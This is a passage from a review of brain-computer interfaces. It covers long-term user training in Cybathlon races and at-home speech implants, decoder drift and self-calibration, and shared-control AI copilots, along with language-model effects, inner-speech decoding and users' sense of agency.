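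Monkeys' goals do change in these experiments, most obviously when the animals get tired or have had enough juice. Losey and colleagues suggest this as one reason performance was often slightly worse late in a session. In Ferrea's experiment, the last phase continued until the monkeys disengaged from the task, and the analysis included only successful trials. Excluding the other trials makes sense for studying motor learning, because a monkey that no longer wants the juice reveals little about how it steers. But it also means that trials in which the animal wanted something other than the target are the most likely to be missing from the data.

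## Trials and long-term use by people with paralysis

Unlike monkeys, people with paralysis can tell researchers what they were trying to do, and some have now used an interface for months or years. A few use one mainly for their own purposes, such as talking to family or doing a job. But their decoders rarely go unchanged for long, because the participants need them to work.

### Training for a race

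The Cybathlon is an international competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. In its 2016 BCI race, pilots with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) controlled a running figure in a video game by EEG. Each coloured stretch of track required one of three commands, and on white stretches the pilot had to send none. A correct command made the figure run faster and a wrong one slowed it down. A pilot with perfect control would finish in 54 seconds, while one who never sent a command would take 162.

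*The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes how two pilots with spinal cord injuries trained, mostly at home. The first pilot was 48, had used BCIs before and had 35 sessions between April and October. The second was 30, had never used one and had 16 sessions between July and October. Both sent one command by imagining or attempting to move both hands, and another by doing the same with both feet. The researchers recalibrated the classifier only twice for each pilot, so it stayed the same for most of their practice.

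| | First pilot, first four racing sessions | First pilot, last four | Second pilot, first four | Second pilot, last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average race time | 139 s | 117 s | 146 s | 118 s |
| Correct commands | 54% | 94% | 82% | 97% |
| Stretches crossed without a false command | 19% | 29% | 34% | 31% |

The pilots became much better at sending the right command but hardly better at not sending unwanted ones. In the competition, the second pilot won gold in 125 seconds. The first pilot set the record of 90 seconds in the morning but took 190 seconds in the final, longer than he would have taken if he had sent no commands. During the final, the EEG pattern that normally accompanied his imagined hand movements had disappeared.

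To find out whether the pilots themselves had changed, Perdikis and colleagues calculated how far apart the EEG patterns for hands and feet were, relative to how much each pattern varied. This measure comes from the EEG itself, so recalibrating the classifier cannot raise it. The patterns moved apart gradually in both pilots and continued to do so after the last recalibration. The researchers also trained a new classifier after every session but discarded most of these because they would have performed about as well as the old one. These results are much better evidence that the users learned than a rising score would be. Iwama's volunteers, by contrast, showed no significant change in brain activity with an adaptive EEG classifier, but they had only one short session.

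Perdikis and colleagues attribute the change to practice with feedback. They argue that if the pilots had found a better mental strategy, the improvement would have been sudden. They also credit the design of the game controls, which the first pilot helped to shape. The classifier could distinguish only two mental tasks, but the game needed three commands. At first, the figure slid under obstacles if the pilot sent nothing for a while. Following his suggestions, the researchers changed this so that it slid when he sent the two commands in quick succession. His median time on those stretches fell from 12.4 to 5.1 seconds. While he was alternating between the two schemes, his race time averaged 130 seconds with the old one and 112 with the new one. So a good part of his improvement came from changing the rules of the interface rather than from gradual learning by his brain or the classifier.

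It is less certain that rare recalibration helped the pilots learn, because the study had no control group. Perdikis and colleagues used competing teams as a comparison instead, since the six that answered a questionnaire had concentrated on machine learning, but those teams also had different pilots. The same laboratory had previously used very similar methods with other disabled users, many of whom never gained control. The researchers suggest this was because those users had too few sessions and did not train with the real application.

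A later champion provides some support. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* (Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of a man with an inherited nerve disease who won the race in 2019 and again in 2020. His team considered recalibrating the decoder only when at least two of three things happened: his most informative EEG features shifted, his accuracy fell below 75 per cent, or he reported difficulty. Even then, they kept the old features where possible. His eight months of training were split by a break of about a year. After the break he went back to racing with the previous year's decoder, which the team adjusted shortly before the second competition. His skill and the signal had evidently lasted well enough for him to start again without a new decoder.

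*Long-Term Mutual Training for the CYBATHLON BCI Race With a Tetraplegic Pilot* (Hehenberger, Kobler and colleagues, 2021) describes a decoder that carried over between sessions and adapted within them. *Competing at the Cybathlon championship for people with disabilities* (Korik, McCreadie and colleagues, 2022) reports on a pilot who trained intermittently over ten years for three events. Because each team had one pilot, nobody can tell how much of a result is due to the method and how much to the person.

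### Finger patterns that did not change

Users do not always change their brain activity, even when doing so would help them. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* studied a woman who had been unable to move or feel her hands for about ten years and had an implant in her parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements. In each trial, she attempted to press with one of five fingers or did nothing, and a classifier identified the finger 1.5 seconds after the cue. Over ten sessions in six weeks, the classifier was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

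Seventy per cent of the errors were confusions between the middle and ring fingers or the ring and little fingers. She knew which fingers the classifier mixed up, and making their patterns more distinct would have raised accuracy. But the distance between those patterns did not increase, either within sessions or over the six weeks, and if anything it shrank. Her finger patterns were arranged similarly to those that brain scans show in able-bodied people, with the thumb far from the others and the last three fingers close together. That arrangement is thought to reflect how people use their hands, and it seems to have persisted through a decade of paralysis.

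She may still have been able to change. She saw only a letter after each attempt, so she could not steer towards a better pattern during the attempt. The researchers also trained a new classifier at the start of each recording day, and in monkeys complete daily retraining disrupts learning. Her mistakes had no particular consequences. The Cybathlon pilots, by contrast, used a decoder that stayed the same for weeks, and they were trying to win a race.

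The researchers left the mapping unaltered to study her natural finger patterns. They point to earlier experiments in which BCI users with continuous feedback did adapt to altered mappings. Users could even learn to produce patterns outside the neural manifold if the mapping changed in small steps, but learning was inconsistent when the change was sudden. In Ferrea's monkeys, parietal activity shifted within 300 trials of a rotation. It therefore seems quite possible that this woman could have separated her ring finger from her middle finger if a stable decoder had required it and given her continuous feedback. The researchers recommend testing this with altered mappings, continuous feedback and more participants.

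### How quickly a decoder goes out of date

A decoder is easier to keep stable with EEG than with implants. Grill, Chestek and colleagues (2026) report in *A roadmap to navigate the future of neural engineering* that the recorded pulse of a single neuron can change in size by an average of 35 per cent from one day to the next, probably because brain tissue moves slightly against the electrodes. They also say that implants with about a hundred electrodes more often have 20 useful ones than 100.

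Wilson and colleagues measured drift in 73 sessions over five years with a man who had a spinal cord injury. One of the two kinds they separated was a baseline shift, in which a neuron fires more or less than before regardless of what the user intends, constantly pushing the cursor in one direction. With a decoder one or two weeks old, this push was typically about 0.8 times as strong as the user's own hardest push, enough to make control almost impossible. Software can remove the shift fairly easily by subtracting each channel's new average.

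The other kind of drift is a change in tuning, which subtraction does not fix. Wilson and colleagues fitted decoders to different sessions and measured the angle between their weights, where 90 degrees would mean that the weights had nothing in common. Two decoders from the same session typically differed by 41 degrees because of noise, while decoders from sessions a week or two apart typically differed by 71 degrees.

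Some of this change may be learning. If the man starts to imagine the movement differently, the tuning changes, just as it does if an electrode moves. Wilson and colleagues list changes in behaviour among the possible causes of drift. Researchers could rule out most of the alternatives in the monkey experiments with stable neurons, but they cannot do so here. The 71 degrees therefore measures how much change the decoder must follow, not how much the user has adapted.

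### Working out what the user was aiming for

The usual way to retrain a decoder is to interrupt the user and present targets. Self-calibrating decoders instead learn from ordinary use, so they must infer the targets. One method uses whatever the user eventually selects as the target. *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* (Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this method with four people, two with ALS and two who had had strokes.

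Suppose a user moves the cursor across an on-screen keyboard and selects the letter T. The software then goes back over the path and assumes that the user was trying to move straight towards T at each moment. It uses simple rules to exclude the parts of the path where the user was probably not steering. For each remaining moment, it pairs the assumed direction with the neural activity, and it refits the decoder to these pairs.

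In 19 sessions, participants first calibrated a decoder in the standard way and typed with it for an average of 16 minutes. They then switched to a decoder that the software had trained on that typing, using inferred targets. They typed 11.4 correct characters a minute with the first decoder and 12.0 with the second, a difference well within chance variation. The inferred targets were therefore about as useful as known ones. Participants used the second decoder for only about 21 minutes on average, so this comparison provides little evidence about drift over days. Jarosiewicz and colleagues report that typing remained stable for hours to days when they added two corrections for changes in firing rates.

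The method gets no data from a user who is reading or hovering over a menu without selecting anything. The newer method in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, by Wilson and colleagues, can also use those periods. It relies on a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of unseen states from something observable. The unseen state is the user's target, and the observations are the cursor's position and the velocity coming out of the decoder:

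1. The software treats the screen as a grid of possible targets, 20 by 20 in this case.
2. At each moment, it calculates how likely the decoded velocity would be if the user were heading for each target. A cursor moving steadily towards the top right makes targets in that corner more likely.
3. It combines these probabilities over time to find the most likely sequence of targets.
4. It labels each moment with the direction to the inferred target and refits the decoder, giving more weight to labels it is confident about.

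The man from the five-year recordings tested this on six days over four weeks. After the first day, the software never received the true targets, although he was still moving to targets the researchers put on the screen. The method consistently outperformed a fixed decoder corrected for baseline shifts, and on most days it outperformed another method designed to match each day's overall pattern of neural activity to the first day's. With the fixed decoder, he took an average of 6.8 seconds to reach a target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, because his signals had drifted partway back.

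In simulations lasting 60 days, daily updates from inferred targets kept the average time at 1.5 seconds, the same as updates from known targets, while a fixed decoder slowed to 9.6 seconds. The updates had to be frequent. A single update after 60 days gave an average of 7.9 seconds, because by then the old decoder's output was too poor to infer the target from.

Wilson and colleagues later trained decoders on recordings of a second man using an implant to write emails, browse the web and read e-books, and tested them on separate recordings with known targets. The hidden Markov method generally needed less data than the method based on selections, but did not quite match a decoder trained on known targets. This is the best evidence that target inference can work when people choose their own goals, although the man did not use the resulting decoders himself.

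### When the guess is wrong

A decoder that trains on its own guesses about what the user intends can learn to repeat its errors. Suppose that drift in the neural signals turns the cursor 20 degrees to the right of where the user intends, and the user doesn't correct it. The software infers a target 20 degrees to the right and trains the decoder to treat that direction as correct. If further drift turns the cursor another 20 degrees to the right the following week, it will be 40 degrees off, and the software will again treat its direction as correct.

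The user usually prevents this by steering back. If the cursor sets off 20 degrees to the right of the target, the user sees the error and corrects it, and the path curves round to the real target. The software can then infer that target and label the whole path accordingly, including the part that went wrong. In simulation, Wilson and colleagues started with decoders that were off by at least 70 degrees. Over five simulated days, both target-inference methods removed most of the error. The method that matches patterns of activity could not, because it doesn't use any information about whether the user reached the target.

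The same inference failed on old recordings when the decoder was badly misaligned. Wilson and colleagues think this is because the user had been correcting a different decoder, so the recorded signals contained no reaction to the new decoder's errors. If so, a self-calibrating decoder still depends heavily on the behaviour of its users, who do no calibration but have to notice errors, care about them and retain enough control to correct them. When Wilson and colleagues weakened the simulated signals, the selection-based method failed because the simulated user made too few successful selections. The hidden Markov method still worked with weaker signals because it could learn from movements that did not end in a selection.

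A user's corrections can also hide a fault, as Jarosiewicz and colleagues explain for baseline shifts. Suppose a shift pushes the cursor right at one centimetre a second, and the user cancels it by constantly pushing left. The average output is now zero, so software that estimates the baseline from recent activity includes the user's extra effort in the baseline. The push remains, and the user has to keep countering it. The researchers avoided this by estimating the push only from fast cursor movements, because a cursor with a rightward bias moves fast to the right more often than to the left, even when the user is compensating.

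When the software infers the target from where the user ends up, the user's adaptation corrects the decoder. When it averages activity instead, it ignores where the user ends up, and the user's adaptation stops the decoder from correcting itself. Neither method can detect an error that the user decides not to correct, such as a near-miss that isn't worth undoing.

### Nearly two years of speech at home

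Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who received 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex in 2023, aged 45. At first a researcher had to be present whenever he used the system. From day 281 his carers could set it up in about 20 minutes, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Within 22 months of the operation he had used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. With his earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and interpreters who could understand his speech, he had managed six or seven words a minute. He also used the implant to control his computer's cursor for about two hours a day, and kept a full-time job.

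When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right. In daily life, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right straight away. He corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. His sentences averaged almost 11 words. If 99 per cent of words were right and errors were independent, about 90 per cent of sentences that long would have no errors, so the decoder was less accurate in daily life than in the test. The researchers acknowledge this gap and note that he often ran several sentences together, which lowers the proportion with no errors.

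The speech decoder retrained in the background all day, and the man could add up to 20 practice sentences in the morning. After each sentence, he rated its accuracy by looking at a button or using the cursor. Sentences he confirmed as correct became new data for the decoder, with about a third held back for testing. The software combined the current day's data with data from three earlier days and kept an updated decoder only if it did better on the held-back sentences. This let the decoder follow recent changes without discarding what it had learned.

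The cursor decoder, by contrast, changed only when he did a calibration task, which took about 17 minutes a day with a linear decoder. From day 654, a neural network trained on many earlier sessions cut the task to nine minutes. The daily task no longer changed the network's weights, but it still adjusted for baseline shifts and retrained the click detector. The published data end 24 days after the switch, too soon to tell whether he went on to learn the fixed network as the monkeys learned their fixed decoders.

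The man changed as well. At first he tried to speak aloud. Over time he switched to moving his face without making a sound, which he said took less effort, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. He did this without being told to, though the researchers had encouraged him to use whatever felt natural and sustainable. In tests, accuracy was over 99 per cent at 31 words a minute when he vocalised, or about 30 correct words a minute. When he was silent, it was 96.5 per cent at 50 words a minute, or about 48 correct words. Accuracy alone would therefore be a misleading measure of the switch, which gave him faster speech for less effort.

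Card and colleagues credit background retraining and the rating and correction tools with letting the system adapt to this switch. Here the user chose a new strategy for his own reasons, and the machine adapted to it. Nothing suggests that his goal changed. He still wanted to say particular sentences, and he found an easier way to do it. He could also set the cursor's speed and click sensitivity, so he chose some of the changes to the machine himself.

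He gave a similar account of the cursor. The researchers had told him to imagine moving a mouse with his right hand, but after a while he stopped thinking about the hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". The second Cybathlon pilot also said that control had become automatic. Learning a skill often feels like this, but Perdikis and colleagues caution that such reports are not hard evidence of learning unless brain activity also becomes easier to separate.

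### Telling the adapters apart

The man's speech signals were much steadier than the cursor signals that Wilson and colleagues studied. Card and colleagues compared, across days, how strongly each electrode's activity changed when he spoke. On three of the four arrays, the similarity between any two days stayed above 0.6, where 1 is identical, even for days more than 18 months apart. This measure is coarse, because an electrode can respond just as strongly to speech overall while its response to particular sounds changes. Still, it suggests that the background retraining had less drift to correct than it would have had in some other users.

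It is hard to say how much he and the system each contributed to his results. Accuracy improved over the months, but meanwhile the decoder kept retraining, engineers replaced its architecture, the software gained new features and he changed how he spoke. Running an early decoder on later recordings could help separate the two contributions. If it performed better on them than on the early ones, he would have adapted to it. If it performed worse, either the signals had drifted or he had adapted in ways that suited it less. His switch to silent speech would make a worse result hard to interpret.

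Wilson and colleagues kept one decoder fixed for a month, and their participant showed no sign of mastering it. But he used it in rotation with two decoders that kept changing, so he had little chance to learn it. The comparison was a fair test of which software tracks drift best, but it provides little evidence of how well he could have adapted to a fixed decoder.

Studies with one or two people have shown that a person can learn to produce more distinct EEG patterns while the decoder hardly changes, and that an implant can remain useful for nearly two years while both the user and the decoder change. Studies this small cannot show how often either happens. Successful users are also probably over-represented, because teams are more likely to write up users who win competitions than users who give up.

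The participants were also unusually cooperative. The man with ALS marked a sentence as correct only if every word was what he had tried to say, including whether a noun was singular or plural. He knew that his ratings would train the decoder, and he estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1 per cent of sentences. The researchers could not check this independently. A tired or hurried user might approve sentences that were only nearly right. Even honest ratings may skew the training data, because sentences that the decoder decodes badly are less likely to get a rating that lets it learn from them.

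He gave most of these ratings with his eyes, which he could still control. Some people with advanced ALS lose control of their eyes too. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, report that auditory neurofeedback training, in which a person hears sounds that reflect their own brain activity, enabled one such patient to spell. Such a patient has to use the interface both to write a sentence and to say whether it is right, so a decoder that gets the sentence wrong may get the correction wrong too.

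## Interfaces in which an AI supplies part of the action

In shared control, the device's action combines the user's decoded signal with a machine's own choice, which usually depends on a guess about the user's goal. An EEG signal may be too weak to steer a robotic arm onto a cup but strong enough to show which cup the user wants, and a computer with a camera can then guide the arm to it. A good score can then come from the user, the decoder or the machine's guess.

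### How the blend works

Many systems use a weighted average, which Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write as:

executed command = α × (machine's command) + (1 − α) × (user's command)

The weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose a robotic hand and two cups are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 20 centimetres. The user wants the cup on the left, 30 degrees from straight ahead, and the decoder reads this correctly. The machine has wrongly guessed the cup on the right, 30 degrees the other way. Both commands are equally strong, and the user and the machine each keep aiming at their own cup.

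| Machine's weight α | Hand sets off | Hand ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 degrees to the left | At the left cup |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Stuck halfway between the cups |
| 0.75 | 16 degrees to the right | At the right cup |

The starting direction changes gradually with α, but the destination switches abruptly at 0.5. With α at 0.75, the user cannot avoid the right cup even by steering directly away from it, because doing so cancels only a third of the machine's push.

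In Collier's experiment, the arm moved only while the user was pushing a joystick, so the user could at least stop it by letting go. Stopping may be harder with a brain signal, since the Cybathlon pilots had much more trouble sending no command than sending the right one.

Many systems raise α as the software becomes more confident in its guess. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that users then often lose authority over the device, and that they must fight the assistance if the guess is wrong. If the software also infers the goal from where the hand is going, its own push will count as evidence for its guess. Self-calibrating decoders have a similar problem when they train on their own errors.

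The method in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) assists towards all the user's plausible goals at once, weighted by how likely each is. In a user study, people finished faster and with less input than they did with a method that picked a single goal. Some changed their strategy, giving only small nudges and letting the machine do the rest. Others preferred the single-goal method and often gave input that opposed the newer method's assistance, although at least one of them still finished faster with the newer method.

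That method uses a model in which people do not adapt to the assistance, but the people who gave small nudges clearly did. A small nudge from one of them might mean "carry on", while the same nudge from someone who expects no help might mean "slightly left", so the software has to distinguish between the two kinds of user.

Assistance is harder when the user's goal is not on the machine's list. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot check whether any goal it knows explains the user's input. If none does, the robot gives control back, watches what the user does and adds the new goal to its list.

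### An AI copilot for EEG

Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles tested shared control with EEG in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). One of the four participants was paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. The laboratory's software kept adapting the decoder, which combined a neural network with a Kalman filter similar to the one in ReFIT.

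The researchers checked that the decoder was detecting attempted movements and not eye movements. In one training task, an instruction such as "Left Leg" appeared at a random place on the screen, so where a person looked was unrelated to the movement they were attempting. The researchers also tried to recover the target's position from the network's internal activity and could not do so reliably. The user's share of the control was therefore probably a motor command.

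In the cursor task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and keep it there for half a second. The cursor copilot was a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, trained by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot improved the paralysed participant's performance 3.9-fold and the other participants' performance 2.1-fold.

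The second task was to move coloured blocks onto crosses with a robotic arm. A camera and a vision model located the blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up or placed a block whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross. The copilot therefore inferred the goal mostly by a simple rule, that the user wanted whatever the arm had reached. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the user had to choose a block and get the arm roughly there, and the machine handled the precise movements.

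With the copilot, the paralysed man moved four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes, as UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports. Without it he could not do the task. Trials with a single block give a better idea of how reliable the system was:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
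|---|---|---|
| Man with paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First able-bodied participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second able-bodied participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third able-bodied participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot made the task possible for him, but he still failed about two thirds of the time. He could finish the four-block task partly because it let him correct mistakes, for example by picking up a block from the wrong cross. The copilot alone probably didn't produce his ten successes, because an arm choosing at random among four blocks and four crosses would make the right pairing about one time in sixteen, or twice in 32 trials.

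The machine got the goal wrong a few times in the study. In four of the man's seven four-block trials, the arm acted on a nearby block or cross only if that target also scored highest on a formula that included the direction he was steering. Twice the arm failed to place a block on a cross it had reached, causing delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it passed over the right block and picked up a wrong one, losing 5.3 seconds. In the other trials the arm acted on distance alone, which avoids errors in interpreting the user's direction but means the user cannot pass over an unwanted block without picking it up.

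These mistakes wasted only seconds because a block on a table can be moved again. The researchers had also chosen every goal, and the vision model was looking for all of them. Someone who wanted to put a block beside a cross, or push it off the table, would have got no help and probably some interference. The vision model can search for other objects, so the list of goals could be much longer, but the machine would then have more goals to confuse.

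In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández notes that the study had one patient, no control group, and tasks that were not meant to resemble daily life. The researchers also selected participants whose EEG responded well. Two other people with spinal cord injuries did not get good enough control from attempted leg movements in a one-day test, though other movements might have worked.

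Fernández believes that this kind of AI reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. That seems right for the choice of block, but it depends on the design. Nagarajan cites comparisons in which more automation reduced workload, while shared control better preserved reliability and the user's agency, particularly when the brain signal was uncertain. Nagarajan recommends that studies report when the system acts by itself, asks for confirmation, does nothing or returns control, because readers can't infer this from a decoder's accuracy.

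### Likely sentences and intended ones

Speech interfaces also share control, except that the machine's contribution is a prediction about language. The decoder estimates how well the neural signal fits various speech sounds, and a language model estimates how likely each possible sentence is. The software multiplies the two and picks the sentence with the highest result:

probability of a sentence, given the signal ∝ (fit between signal and sentence) × (probability of the sentence in ordinary language)

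Suppose a man tries to say "Take me to Ned" through an interface that combines his signal with a language model. The signal fits "Ned" three times as well as "bed", but the language model assigns "bed" 60 times the probability of "Ned". The combined odds are 20 to 1 for "bed", so the interface produces "Take me to bed". To get "Ned", the signal would have to fit "Ned" more than 60 times as well as "bed".

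Using a language model to interpret the signal usually helps the user, because people say likely things more often than unlikely ones. The model can recover a sentence from a signal that would otherwise produce nonsense. But it can also hide errors. A carer who read "Take me to mbed" would ask again, but would have no reason to question "Take me to bed", even if the user had meant something else.

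The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A language model tends to change unusual sentences into more common ones, so names, jokes and unexpected opinions are presumably distorted most. A system could get 99 per cent of words right and still be unreliable for the parts of a message that a listener could not have guessed.

The user can catch such errors by reading the output, as the man with ALS did when he rated his sentences at home. Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that explicit estimates of uncertainty could make decoders more robust, and list where decoded output comes from among the ethical questions. An interface could, for example, highlight words where the language model's prediction had outweighed the neural signal. The man who wanted Ned would then see that "bed" was doubtful, and so would his carer.

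### Inner speech

Most speech interfaces require users to attempt to speak, which is tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an implant could decode words that people only imagine saying. They recorded from four people with severe speech impairments, including the man with ALS who used his implant at home.

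Three participants tried a real-time decoder while silently saying sentences shown on a screen. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates (the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words in the sentence) were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, which two people tried, the rates were between 26 and 54 per cent. These rates are far worse than the best results for attempted speech, but all three preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked more natural.

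Inner speech resembled a weaker version of attempted speech. The neural patterns for different words had much the same arrangement in both, but were closer together when people only imagined the words. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode inner speech at better than chance. The same areas also responded to words people heard or read. A classifier using activity from one area of one woman's brain could tell which of seven words she was listening to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for words she tried to say aloud.

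Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. One woman had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions, which people often do by silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The researchers could decode each of the three directions from her speech area better than chance. They could not when she had only one arrow to remember or saw the sequence as a drawing of connected lines, so hand movements are an unlikely explanation. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

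In another task, two people counted shapes of a particular colour. The decoded numbers tended to rise during the count, as expected if the two were counting silently. A normal language model could have produced this rise by itself, because "four" often follows "three". The researchers therefore used a model that allowed only numbers and ignored their order, so the rise had to come from the neural signal. The rise did not appear when they ran the same analysis on sentences.

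Kunz and colleagues also asked people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but they were mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish the output because they could not tell whether it reflected what people had thought. The implant did pick up fragments of speech that people were using to think and did not intend to send, but this does not mean that it read their private thoughts.

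The researchers tested two ways to block unintended speech:

- **Training the decoder to ignore it.** They labelled recordings of inner speech as silence and trained a decoder on these together with attempted speech. It decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced very little during inner speech. This works partly because average neural activity differs between attempting and imagining a word, even in a man who could move only his eyes. They tested the method only on recordings.
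- **A silent password.** For people who want to use inner speech, the system stays locked until it detects a keyword that the user says internally. In real-time tests with one woman, it was right 98.75 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to one mistake in 80 attempts.

The first method was trained on sentences that people had been told to imagine, so it may do less well with spontaneous thoughts. The password controls when the decoder is active but does not separate messages from other inner speech while the decoder is unlocked. If a user pauses mid-sentence to consider whether to mention something, the interface might output it before they decide.

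People think of many sentences they decide not to say, and that decision is part of their intention, so a closer connection to the brain does not necessarily convey intentions more faithfully. A decoder can partly detect the decision from the difference between attempted and imagined speech. An interface that relies on inner speech alone loses much of that signal and needs a substitute, such as a password.

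### Scoring an interface without knowing the goal

The copilot needs a list of goals and a speech decoder needs a language. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to train an interface that knows neither the task nor the meaning of the user's commands. They start from the idea that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. Their software therefore looks for the interface with the highest mutual information between commands and outcomes, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

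score = *H*(command) − *H*(command, given the situation before and after it)

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a user presses four keys equally often, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about each press. If each key moves a cursor in a different direction, the movement reveals which key was pressed and the score is 2 bits. If two of the keys do the same thing, the score falls to 1.5 bits. The score is zero if the machine ignores the keys or if the user gives up and presses only one key.

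In the main user study, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to targets while the software rotated the mouse's directions by an unknown angle. The software tried up to 30 angles for each person, scored each over ten attempts and used the scores to choose the next angle. In under 30 minutes, it found interfaces that worked much better than random ones, without any information about the targets. Across people and angles, the score correlated strongly with how close the cursor stayed to the target (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match).

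For most people the software settled near either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which moves the cursor in exactly the opposite direction from the mouse. People find a full reversal fairly easy to learn, so the second solution is not a bad one. But it shows that the software converged on a mapping people could use consistently, rather than on what they meant by moving the mouse to the right, and people had to do the rest of the adapting.

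The correlation is real, but the formula does not fully explain it. At any given rotation of the mouse, each command moves the cursor differently, except when the cursor is stuck at the edge of the screen. The command can therefore be inferred from the movement even if the user is completely confused, so the exact score depends mainly on how varied the commands are. In practice, a small neural network estimated the score from a few attempts, and it may have detected regular behaviour more easily.

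The score also failed on data from a video game in which players land a spacecraft with the help of an assistant that prevents crashes by ignoring many of their commands. When Reddy and colleagues measured how much each command revealed about the next moment, better interfaces got lower scores. When they instead measured each command's effect on the end of the game, better interfaces got higher scores, because a player who has not crashed still has some influence over where the spacecraft lands.

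So the same assistant reduces a player's control over the next moment and increases it over the final result. The method needs no list of goals, but Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the timescale in advance. That person must know whether the user cares about each movement or only about the result. The method has been tried only on small interfaces, with at most eight adjustable numbers.

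Reddy and colleagues suggest that the method could eventually help people who are completely locked in and can give little or no other feedback. The locked-in patient who spelled with an implant had to learn to control his brain activity through sounds. An interface that found a usable mapping from his commands alone might shorten that process. However, a brain signal is much noisier than mouse input, and many of its variations are not commands.

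### Whether users can tell who is in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues measured it in 24 people who steered a robotic arm to a can while the machine's weight α varied between 0 and 1. The more the machine contributed, the less people felt in control, even though the arm took a shorter path and the machine always had the correct target.

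That result suggests the feeling of control is a reasonable guide to the user's real share of it, but other experiments contradict this. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. When the dot responded 0.4 or 0.7 seconds after a key press, students felt more in control with this help, even though the computer carried out fewer of their commands. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the help made no difference to how much in control they felt or how quickly they finished.

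In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found something similar with EEG. Fifteen people moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. In some trials the cursor moved at random, regardless of their brain activity, yet on average people reported controlling it in 39 per cent of these trials. They were more likely to report control when the cursor happened to go the right way. How well the decoder had read their brain activity explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers.

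These participants were beginners, and EEG control is slow and unreliable, so they had good reason to judge by the result. Experienced users may have other evidence to use. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a tetraplegic man, proficient with an implant, whose motor cortex activity reflected whether the feedback matched his command and varied with his judgements of agency. But knowing about the help may not be enough to correct the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites research in which people's judgements of agency followed their performance even when they knew that outside factors were largely responsible for it.

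The results are consistent if people notice visible conflict and success rather than the machine's share of the action. Collier's participants could see the arm moving somewhere other than where they were pushing the joystick. Wen's students could hardly tell which delayed movement came from which key press, but they could see the dot reaching the square.

Collier and colleagues propose monitoring the sense of agency during use by measuring the angle between the user's command and the executed one. In the example with two cups, that angle is 14 degrees when α is 0.25 and 46 degrees when it is 0.75. But if the machine had predicted the left cup, the angle would be zero for any α, even with the user's command disconnected. The angle may well track how much control people feel they have, but for the same reason it would not reveal that a machine had taken over if it moved in the direction they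 commanded.

Feedback that exaggerates users' success can also change how they use an interface. *Mine Works Better* describes research in which EEG users received such feedback. Those who had been producing few successful commands improved, but those who had been doing well got worse. A copilot that hides mistakes could plausibly have the same effects, by encouraging beginners and making skilled users careless.

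Feeling in control matters in its own right, since people may abandon a device that doesn't seem to respond to them. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control of a robot than with full automation, even though automation took much less effort. When Collier's own participants could set α with a dial, it stayed near 0.5 in about half of the trials. But the dial started there, and participants didn't touch it during two thirds of the trials, so this result gives little idea of how much help people want.

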